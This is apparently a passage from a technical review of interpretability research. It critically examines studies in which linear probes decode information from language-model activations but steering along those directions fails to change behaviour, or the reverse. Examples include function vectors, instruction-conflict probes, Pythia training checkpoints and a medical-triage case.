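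Eight of the heads or groups of heads that Quirke tested this way repaired at least 82 percent of the damage in their own prompts, but none of them carried a computation into a different prompt. Restoring an activation in the same prompt returns everything the head contributed, including information about format and context, so it cannot show which part mattered. Identifying that part requires a control that keeps the computation the same.

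Quirke does not conclude that the models lack a transferable signal for the computation. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and the signal could be in MLP layers or spread over many heads. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, pushing activations along such a signal raised the rate of switched answers from 4 to 94 percent, compared with 33 percent for the best control of equal size. But the signal appeared in compact form in only one of three training runs. So the method can work, but nobody knows whether it would detect the kind of signal the larger models might use.

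### Why a failed test is weak evidence

When steering has no effect, the direction may be in the wrong layer. Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang and colleagues compared that layer with the one where steering works best in each of three models, numbering layers from zero. The last column shows how much steering at four middle-to-late layers raised the probability of joy.

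| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Effect on joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.549 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.415 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.022 |

At layer 27 of the Qwen model, steering along the joy direction raised the score by 0.021, and steering along a random direction raised it by 0.019. A researcher who had tried only that layer might have concluded that the model does not use the emotion it represents. The similar results are not very surprising, because layer 27 is the last layer, so no later attention or MLP layer can respond to the change.

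The paper's headline figure, that steering is about 26 times stronger in the right layers, comes from comparing steering at four layers with steering at one. With a single layer in each case, layer 18 was about seven times as effective as layer 27 (0.152 against 0.021), and even this ratio is unreliable because the smaller number is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues also argue that the best layers for steering always lie between 48 and 74 percent of a model's depth, but three models are too few to establish that, especially since MiniCPM hardly responded to steering at four layers in that range. Probe accuracy is still of some use as a guide to where steering works, since it correlated with steering effects across layers at 0.36 to 0.55.

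An effect can also fade before it reaches the output. Bigelow and colleagues trained linear probes that accurately predicted Llama's emotion ratings from its activations while it read a story. Adding the probe's weights to the activations at a single layer left the ratings unchanged. Probes on the following layers detected the change, but it disappeared within a few layers. When they steered at about seven neighboring layers at once, the effect lasted to the output. Steering with mean differences instead of probe weights worked at a single layer.

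They attribute the fading to later layers that correct the change. That is plausible given other evidence of self-repair, but the later probes may instead have failed to detect a vector that was still present. A vector added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and each layer's probe has its own weights. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by measuring whether later layers write the opposite of the added vector into the stream. Either way, the failure at one layer was not evidence that emotions have no effect on how Llama rates a story.

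Models also differ greatly in how they respond to the same method. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used function vectors and the related task vectors on 11 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and counted how often a vector restored at least 90 percent of the accuracy the model reached with five worked examples. With the original settings, function vectors did so in 20 percent of model-task pairs. Searching over strengths and the number of attention heads used to build the vector raised this to 52 percent. Task vectors reached 35 percent.

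The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and in some models steering had no effect at any layer. When one version of Mistral-7B was tested on naming capitals, the function vector had no effect until Da Silva and colleagues built it from 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. For a model of this size, the original method would have used at most 16 heads. The figures after the search are somewhat optimistic because they report the best of many settings on only 50 test items. The percentages also do not carry over to probes, because these vectors are not probe directions. The gap between 20 and 52 percent is still a good reason to search before reporting a null result.

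### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva explain much of this variation with a formula. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. A small push v changes the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, by Jv. The matrix J contains the rate at which each logit responds to each entry of the activation. The probability of token i then changes by about

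pᵢ × (its logit change − the average logit change)

where the average weights each token by its probability. Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives the covariance between two quantities: whether a token belongs to the concept, and how much its logit changes. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

effect ≈ SD(Jv) × SD(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

where r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest.

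**Capacity**, the first factor, is the spread of the logit changes. It is zero if the push leaves the logits unchanged or raises them all equally, in which case the probabilities stay the same. **Responsiveness**, the second factor, is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when P is one half and only 0.01 when P is one in 10,000. **Alignment** is the correlation, which is positive if the push favors the concept's tokens and negative if it favors others.

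Suppose the next word is "great", "fine" or "bad", with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only "great" expresses the concept. A push changes the three logits by +1, 0 and −1 per unit of push. Capacity is then 0.70, responsiveness 0.40 and alignment 0.79, and their product is 0.22. A push of size 0.1 should therefore raise the probability of "great" by about 0.022, which is close to the exact increase of 0.023.

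None of the three factors depends on how much the model's activations vary along v in ordinary runs, so a direction can score high on all of them even if the model never uses it.

Shafran and Geva tested how much each factor matters for larger pushes, using 16,000 text passages, 50 concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered with mean differences at one of the last eight tokens, measured the change in the concept's probability at the end, and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 percent and low responsiveness by 95 percent. With low alignment, steering could make the concept less likely, and when all three factors were low the effect was nearly zero. The formula guarantees this pattern for very small pushes, so the experiment mainly confirms that it also holds for pushes of a practical size.

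Only a few directions have much capacity. Their median effective number ranged from 23 to 47 across the four models, or about 1 percent of the residual stream's dimensions, and the directions changed with the text. A push changes the whole output distribution by an amount that grows with the square of capacity. A mean difference with 1.9 times the capacity of a random vector of the same length should change the output about 3.6 times as much, so random directions are an easy baseline to beat.

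Low responsiveness means that steering cannot easily introduce a concept into text where it does not fit. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5 percent of the probability steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5 percent. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that 2.5 percent is 3,200 tokens, so many tokens could still gain probability. But a steering test on prompts where the concept could hardly come up is likely to fail whether or not the model uses the direction.

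Alignment depends heavily on context too. For each text, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would most increase the concept's probability. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different texts were almost perpendicular, and in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. A direction taken from one text kept less than 10 percent of its alignment in another text at early layers and at most 40 percent at later ones. But they fitted each direction to a single text, so the low similarity does not rule out a direction that works moderately well in all the texts, as mean differences often do. Varying alignment could also explain why Braun's steering vectors had the wrong effect on many individual questions.

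Position within a text matters in the same way. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push toward green had more than three times as much capacity at the final token as at earlier ones, but its alignment there was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Steering at "green" therefore had 3.2 times as much effect on the answer as steering at the final token, even though "green" came seven tokens earlier.

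Shafran and Geva used these results to build better probes for steering. For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe restricted to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. Compared with ordinary probes, the median steering score rose by 118 percent in Gemma-2-9B, 57 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, 23 percent in Mistral-7B and 17 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. Ordinary probes had evidently relied in part on directions that separate the classes but barely affect the output. The restricted probes often steered about as well as mean differences, so they are mainly useful when one direction has to both detect a concept and steer it.

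## Cases where separable information did not drive behavior

Researchers have often found that a probe works but intervening along the same direction does not change the model's behavior. The information may be an inert copy, which nothing later in the network uses. But the intervention can also fail when the model does use the information. The researcher may have intervened at a layer or token where the model had already used it or did not yet depend on it. The probe may have found the wrong direction, like the second entry in the earlier two-number example. Or the test may have had another flaw, such as an intervention that was too weak.

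### Information the task never required

One way to study unused information is to train a network on a task where that information cannot help. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected about 70,000 sentence pairs from a large dataset in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. They trained some networks on these pairs and others on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then froze the networks and trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences. They repeated the procedure for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

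The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, for a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random initial word vectors, property varied | Random initial word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
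| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probes did about equally well whether or not the property varied in training, so we cannot infer from their scores whether the property was useful for the task. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy on tense fell by about 20 points without them.

The experiment does not quite show that the networks ignored tense. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still react arbitrarily to the present tense, and Ravichander and colleagues did not alter the activations to find out. Their automatic tense labels also matched the probing dataset's labels for only 89 percent of sentences, so some sentences in other tenses probably remained in the training data. The probes were small neural networks, not linear classifiers.

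In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used artificial strings of the letters a and b, where one string "follows" from another if both start with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings, regardless of the answer. Probes could still detect the c well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units did the task just as well but kept less information about the c, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

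*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) looks for unused information in Llama-3.2-1B by separating internal features that affect only a probe's score from those that affect only the model's next-token prediction. For three of four concepts, removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score but none of the model's top predictions. (The probe for the fourth concept, truthfulness, was only 55 percent accurate.) Removing the prediction-only features changed every top prediction and left the probe's score almost the same. These results follow largely from how the researchers chose the two sets. The comparison also leaves out features that affect both, which would connect the probe to the model's behavior.

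Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found another case where the model appears not to use information that probes can decode. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the model must always close the most recently opened bracket. Probes could predict how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy on those versions. Removing a few directions for the distance between brackets also had almost no effect, although removing the same number of random directions did substantial damage. By contrast, blocking attention from closing brackets to the matching opening brackets lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention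 to a random position.

However, the probes read the residual stream after the second and final layer, when attention has already located the matching bracket. If the researchers also removed the directions there, the result shows only that the output layer does not depend on them. Sharma and colleagues report that the same information helps attention select the right bracket, so the model probably uses it earlier.

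### Information at the wrong time or position

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied timing in a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into square patches and gives each patch a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the whole image, and the final classifier normally uses only that token. They trained the model to count up to ten black shapes, which it did with 100 percent accuracy.

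Researchers patched activations between an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed. In one test, they copied the remaining shape's activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, even though the shape is the same in both images. They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token.

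| Token | Where probe accuracy first exceeds 90 percent | Where patching changes the count |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Final layers | Early and middle layers |
| CLS | Middle layers | Final layers |

Huang and Chang offer what they call a preliminary explanation based on timing. In the middle layers, attention moves information from the object tokens to CLS, so changing the object tokens changes the answer. By the final layers, a linear probe can read the count from the object tokens, but attention no longer passes it to CLS. A probe can already read the count from CLS in the middle layers, but later layers keep adding information from the object tokens, which can override a patch made to CLS at that stage. A probe can therefore detect information after the model has used it, or before the model's answer depends on it.

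The architecture guarantees part of this result. There is no more attention after the last layer, so changing an object token there can't affect the classifier's output. Similarly, in a language model, only the current token's activation after the last layer affects the next-token prediction. A successful probe on any other token there can't be evidence that the model uses the information at that point.

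The low probe accuracy in the middle layers is harder to interpret because Huang and Chang trained each probe on about 750 tokens with 768 entries each, and more data might have made the count easier to decode. But the patching results suggest that these tokens hold only part of the count. When the source image had three shapes and the target had one, patching the shared shape raised the answer to two but never to three.

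Copies of the information at other positions can also hide its effect on behavior. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts with five worked examples of a task, such as writing a word in capitals. A simple classifier used the activation at the end of the last example to identify which of eight tasks the prompt contained, with 100 percent accuracy. This is expected because the answer in an example often reveals the task.

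Replacing that activation with the average activation from another task never made the model do the other task, at any of the 28 layers. Setting it to zero at layer 14 didn't impair the original task either, so the remaining examples were evidently enough for the model to do it. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the activations of all the example answers at layer 8, the model switched tasks in 94 percent of trials for one pair of tasks, but the average over all 56 pairs was 16.7 percent, and 40 pairs stayed below 10 percent. They attribute the differences to whether the two tasks have similar answer formats. Redundancy across the examples explains why replacing one activation failed for the pairs where replacing all of them worked, but it doesn't explain the failures for the other pairs.

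### Directions that separate but do not steer

Chat models receive instructions from the developer, through a system prompt, and from the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when these instructions conflict, for example when the developer asks for a bulleted list and the user asks for a numbered one. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 percent of such conflicts.

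They trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which side would win. At their best layers, the linear discriminant reached a balanced accuracy of 97 percent, logistic regression 92 percent and the mean difference 81 percent. The three directions had little in common, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30. For four of the conflicts, they then steered the model toward the system prompt at layer 12:

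| Direction | Responses that followed the system prompt (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 13.2 |
| Linear discriminant | 15.6 |
| Probe trained on one conflict, strength 5 | 11 to 26 |
| Average of the four single-conflict probes, strength 5 | 39.5 |
| Average of the four single-conflict probes, strength 7 | 53.0 |

These figures exclude broken text. One setting appeared to double compliance to 27.6 percent, but 98.3 percent of its responses were repetition loops.

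At layer 12, the discriminant separated the outcomes of these four conflicts best but hardly steered the model. This agrees with what Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment. Averaging the probes probably helped because it weakened the parts specific to one conflict and kept the parts they shared.

The evidence for the averaged direction has gaps. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the mean difference, the natural comparison, and they describe no random-direction control. Each conflict had two versions, depending on which side gave which instruction, and steering had no effect in two of the eight versions. At least one apparent success was a scoring error, because the model had switched from the past tense to the future and the scoring program counted this as the present.

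It is also unclear whether the probes detect a general signal for which side will win. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each prompt and which side gave which instruction reached 80 percent. It added up these factors separately, so it could not learn, for example, that a model tends to follow a request for numbered lists no matter which side makes it. A better baseline might have come closer to 97 percent. In two other models, probes trained on one category of conflict averaged only 50 and 56 percent on the other categories.

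*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles. Many properties of the puzzles were linearly decodable, but removing the probes' directions had about the same effect as removing random ones. Replacing a network's whole internal state had a much stronger effect, so the state does matter. Either the probes found parts of it that the network doesn't use, or other parts contain the same information.

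### Null results that leave other explanations open

Sometimes the evidence is only that probe scores and behavior do not vary together. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 32 models to recover which word in a sentence depends grammatically on which. They compared the probes' accuracy with each model's score on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

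None of the three kinds of probe significantly predicted which models did better on BLiMP overall. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, the only significant correlations were for anaphor agreement, such as choosing "herself" rather than "himself". But a control probe unrelated to sentence structure also predicted one of the phenomena, so an isolated correlation is weak evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that probe accuracy does not predict grammatical performance at all. For their most standard probe, the reported regression implies a correlation of about 0.28 between probe accuracy and the overall score. With 32 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

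They also compared the probe and the model on individual sentence pairs in four difficult parts of the benchmark, checking whether the probe found the link that matters for each pair, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four parts, one was right and the other wrong on 40 to 60 percent of pairs for most models. But this rate of disagreement depends on how often each is right. If a probe is right on 90 percent of pairs and a model on 40 percent, they must disagree on at least half, even if the model succeeds only where the probe does.

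The study gives good reason not to use a probe's score as a substitute for testing a model's grammar. But it included no interventions, so it leaves open whether the models use grammatical structure.

**Readability during training.** *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared probing and steering during training in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The study covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each of eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, Xun trained probes on four families of simple tasks and steered along the probes' directions.

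The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model from the first checkpoint on. The models' own outputs took much longer to reflect the correct answer. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training. Steering rarely had a detectable effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, its effect was within two standard deviations of the average effect of random directions. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering made the correct answer less likely. The only significant positive effect was in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and it was gone by step 16,000.

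Xun describes this as a lag between readability and causal effect, but the data show neither the start nor the end of a lag. The information was already readable at the first checkpoint, and it might have been just as readable in an untrained network. Steering never produced a lasting positive effect. It could hardly have worked at the start, because the outputs then contained almost no information about the answer. About two of the 48 results should fall outside the two-standard-deviation band by chance, so the five that did may not mean much, although the four early negative ones are harder to dismiss as a group.

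The study also finds that the activations' typical size along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold during training, while the effect of a push stayed below 0.11 percent of that size. Xun infers that the models use the direction less and less. But the push always had length 1, so this percentage falls as the activations grow, even if the push's effect stays the same. A fairer measure is the effect of a push as large as the activations' typical size. If the effect grows in proportion to the push, such a push would change the final 12-billion-parameter model's preference for the correct answer by only about 0.005 logits.

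These small effects are good evidence against using the probes' directions to steer Pythia, but weaker evidence that the models do not use the information. Xun chose the probe's direction as the most direct test of whether readable information can steer a model. But in several of the comparisons described earlier, probe weights steered much less effectively than mean differences. In the two largest models, the effects were smaller than the typical effect of a random direction, so they are unresolved by Xun's own rule.

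**Risk-taking after gains and losses.** People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and less after they settle the loss. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, asked whether the language model Gemma 3 4B represents this distinction and acts on it. They used 756 pairs of prompts to compute the mean difference in layer 18 activations between settled and open outcomes. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91 percent of new pairs, and the figure was 81 percent for prompts that asked the model to choose a wager or investment.

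The researchers then added the direction to the model's activations at the last token while the model chose an amount to bet and a risk level from 1 to 5. Positive multiples of the direction point toward settled outcomes.

| Push | Mean change in wager (Swiss francs) | Mean change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.050 |
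| +150 | +12.8 | −0.080 |

The wagers rose slightly whichever way Walsh and Barkett pushed, so there is no sign that the direction controls them. The evidence on risk levels is less clear, because they fell as the push increased and rose when it was negative. These changes are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so they may be noise. The median change was zero at every strength, which Walsh and Barkett emphasize, but risk levels are whole numbers, so the median stays at zero unless at least half of the answers move in the same direction.

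The pushes may also have been too small. The settled and open versions differed along the direction by an average of 417 in the training pairs and 137 in the prompts about wagers and investments. If these figures are for a vector of length 1, as the pushes are, only the strongest push exceeded the natural difference. Walsh and Barkett argue that a weak push should at least have the opposite effect when its sign is reversed, but if the effect is too small to detect, the opposite effect would be too.

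As a positive control, Walsh and Barkett steered the model while it labeled each outcome as realized or paper. The share of "realized" answers rose from 14.0 to 19.8 percent at a steering strength of +100 and fell to 12.0 percent at −100. These shifts were as expected, but the model's accuracy stayed near 50 percent. The test also used a slightly different direction, and some prompts contained the instruction twice by mistake. Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that steering at other layers, at all tokens or at several layers together might work better.

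**Checks before calling a direction inert.** *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) specified in advance that its steering test would count only if steering at the answer token could change the answer. Steering there changed the answer in none of 400 cases, so the paper called the test uninterpretable instead of reporting a null result. Studies of failures in medical tasks also need this kind of positive control.

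A weak probe can also explain a null result. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 did not change behavior, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Even the weakest probe significantly outperformed a shuffled-label baseline. But the three directions came from different models, so the difference may be due to the models rather than probe quality.

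*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends testing several directions together if a single direction has no effect. In one of its models, removing 16 directions still had no selective effect. The paper concludes that the information is mixed with that model's general abilities.

### Steering without a readable answer

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studies function vectors in six models for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Each vector is the mean difference in activations between prompts with 15 worked examples and prompts with none. To look for the correct answer inside the model, the study applies the model's output layer to earlier activations, as Billa did. This method, called the logit lens, is not a trained probe, so a linear probe might find the answer where the logit lens does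 not.

In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded on more than 10 percent of items, while the logit lens ranked the correct answer in its top ten for less than 10 percent of items at every layer. The reverse happened in only three combinations. The gap was especially large for capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88.0 percent and the logit lens at most 5.6 percent. Small neural networks trained to read the answers succeeded in five of the ten cases. The study did not include ordinary linear probes.

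The vector and the lens involve different information, which makes the mismatch less surprising. The vector supplies an instruction, such as to name the capital, while the logit lens measures whether the answer is readable in runs without worked examples. The function vector captures the difference between prompts with and without worked examples, which a linear probe could probably detect very easily. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering with the vector also made the answer itself readable, raising the logit lens's score for the colors of objects from 1.2 to 91.8 percent.

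Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. Steering on capitals counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, but the logit lens is correct only if it predicts the answer's first token immediately. Even in steered runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the lens predicted the correct capital in at most 7.8 percent of cases. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's next-token prediction. If the study included that layer for steered runs, as it did for unsteered ones, the model must usually have produced other tokens before the capital, or the two measures must have used different target tokens.

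The scoring is even more lenient for naming a word's first letter, the task with the largest gap (96.0 percent against 4.7 percent), because three tokens of unrelated text could easily contain the right letter.

The study's evidence about the vectors themselves does not depend on this comparison. When the output layer was applied directly to function vectors that steered with more than 90 percent accuracy, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly unrelated to the correct answers. Researchers therefore cannot judge from a function vector's highest-scoring tokens whether it will work.

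## Separability as an explanation of why a model fails

When a model gives a wrong answer but a probe reads the right one from its activations, researchers often conclude that the model knows the answer but does not act on it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a probe trained on last-layer activations from trials in which the model had picked the wrong candidate. The probe found the right one out of about 50 in 73.9 percent of these trials, which the paper presents as support for the hypothesis that the information was "present but not used".

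The conclusion matters because it suggests a remedy. If a model's activations already encode the right answer, a small edit to them might make the model output it. Otherwise, the model needs more training or better input.

### Rival explanations

The argument infers a cause of failure from the gap between a probe's score and the model's score. At least four other explanations can produce the same gap:

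| Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The probe did the work | Train the same classifier on the text alone or on the earliest layers |
| The data were confounded | Score the probe separately within each source |
| The behavior was mismeasured | Rescore the answers, and examine the probabilities behind them |
| The probe reads a decision already made | Balance the chosen answers against the correct ones |

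The probe has an advantage over the model because it learns from hundreds of labeled examples, while the model usually gets only an instruction. If a classifier trained only on the words of the question did equally well, the probe's accuracy would not show that the model had computed the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore compares every probe with a baseline that uses only the question's text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares its probes with classifiers based on words and sentence embeddings, on queries with misleading surface cues.

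Even a probe that beats these baselines does not show that the information went unused. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 55 percent and the correct answer 45 percent. A probe on the last layer could probably identify the correct answer, but the information did affect the output, just not enough to make the correct answer the most likely one.

### When the output already contains the answer

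Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a clear case of this. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent. A probe tested on logical structures it had not seen in training separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

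Most of this information was also in the model's output. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training. This difference was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model always answered "yes", and it averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from zero to a value fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81.0 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4 percent, mainly because it shifted the logit differences until they were centered on zero.

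In larger versions of the model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was at most 0.010 above that of the logit difference. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 94.3 percent when it had to choose between "yes" and "no", but only 84.8 percent when it answered freely, because 113 of its free replies contained neither word.

The probe's AUROC of 0.964 also overstates how well the smallest model judged whether a conclusion followed. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, probably because many of the invalid ones were implausible on their own. The tasks are artificial, so the split between threshold and hidden information may differ on other tasks. But researchers can easily compare the probe with the output logits, and without that comparison they cannot tell whether the information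 is hidden at all.

### Missed hazards in medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked it to identify hazards, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and recommend an action. Physicians had judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard. A program searched the model's replies for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor", and by this count the model detected 65 of the 144, a sensitivity of 45.1 percent. A probe at layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe the difference between these two figures as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior.

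The 53-point gap comes from subtracting sensitivity from AUROC, which measure different things. The model's replies were right in 281 of the 400 cases (70.3 percent), and the probe was right in 96.3 percent, so the gap in accuracy is 26 points.

The phrase search also failed to count many good replies. The model often gave its advice in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the list. A refined search raised sensitivity to 72.9 percent. By that count, at least 40 of the 79 supposed misses were detections. The original list also had no phrases related to privacy, although 21 of the hazards concern it.

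**Two sources.** One physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half are real messages from patients. Hazards make up 132 of the 200 written cases but only 12 of the 200 real messages, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the source. Basu and colleagues do not report how well, but it follows from the counts. Suppose every written case gets a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0. A random hazard outscores a random harmless case if the hazard is a written case and the harmless one a real message. If both come from the same source they tie, which counts as half:

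AUROC = (132/144)(188/256) + ½ [(132/144)(68/256) + (12/144)(188/256)] ≈ 0.83

This classifier knows nothing about medicine, and it would still be right in 320 of 400 cases.

The source of a message cannot explain all of the probe's accuracy, however. An accuracy of 96.3 percent means 15 errors. Even if all 15 were among the written cases, the probe would be right on 92.5 percent of those, compared with 66 percent for always answering "hazard". The overall accuracy shows much less about the real messages, because the probe could have missed all 12 hazards among them and made only three other errors. Basu and colleagues do not report the probe's results separately for each source. A hospital would need the results for real messages, since all its messages would be real.

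The probe's AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing. It was lowest at layer 3, at 0.954, and no later layer exceeded the layer 0 score by as much as 0.02. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens of the prompt, which in the earliest layers gives roughly a summary of which words occur. A classifier trained on the words alone might therefore have done nearly as well, but the study did not include one.

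To support the claim that the model knows about the hazards it misses, the probe has to detect those hazards. It made only 15 errors in all, so it must have detected at least 64 of the 79 hazards the model missed. But 70 of those 79 are written cases, so a probe that called every written case a hazard would have detected 70.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the misses. For their main vector, they subtracted the average activation on misses from the average on hits, scaled the difference to length 1, and added a multiple of it at layer 23. They did the same at layer 22.

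| Vector | Strength | Misses fixed (of 79) | Hits broken (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits minus misses, layer 23 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Hits minus misses, layer 23 | 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Hits minus misses, layer 22 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Hits minus misses, layer 22 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Random direction | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

At strength 1, each vector fixed exactly as many cases as it broke. Rerunning the model without steering should, on average, also fix as many cases as it breaks. If the model is right on case i with probability pᵢ, a miss followed by a hit and a hit followed by a miss both have probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The model sampled its original replies at random but always chose the most probable token in the steered runs, so some replies would probably have changed even without steering.

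At strength 10, however, Basu and colleagues' vector fixed 19 cases and broke 4, which would be very unlikely if fixes and breaks were equally probable (p ≈ 0.003). They ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, their vector fixed ten more cases than it broke, while a random direction broke six more than it fixed, so the direction probably matters.

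It is less clear what the vector changed. Basu and colleagues computed it from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. At least half of the "misses" they used to compute it were replies whose wording the program did not recognize, so some of the 19 fixes may be the same advice in wording that it did recognize. They argue that the faulty phrase search does not bias the comparison because it applies to steered and unsteered replies alike, but a change of wording could still count as a fix. They also report steering results only for hazards. A vector that made the model recommend urgent care to everyone would fix many misses and break few hits, so detecting it would require results for the harmless cases.

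Basu and colleagues also argue that the model "knows that it knows", because their vector separates hits from misses with an AUROC of 0.814 and a d′ of 0.97. They again seem to have calculated these figures from the same cases they used to compute the vector. Measured this way, groups of 65 and 79 cases that differed only by chance would reach the same d′ if the activations varied equally along about 34 dimensions.

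Two other methods did worse. Setting 20 hazard-related features in a sparse autoencoder to fixed values changed none of the classifications, and neither did a control with random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. But replacing activations with an autoencoder's approximation of them usually disturbs a model at least a little, so the complete lack of change may mean that the edit never took effect. In Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts, switching off hazard-related concepts corrected 17 misses but turned 25 hits into misses. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and turned 29 hits into misses, which again resembles the changes from running the model a second time.

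The study is reasonable evidence that these edits would not make the model safe for triage. Its suggestion that the gap may be a fundamental property of language models is much too strong, because most of the measured gap could come from the scale, the phrase search and the mix of sources.

### "Overthinking" on medical exam questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to identify and correct a particular type of failure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times, writing out its reasoning each time. When at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labeled any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens as "overthinking". A language model sorted most of the remaining wrong answers into factual errors and logical errors.

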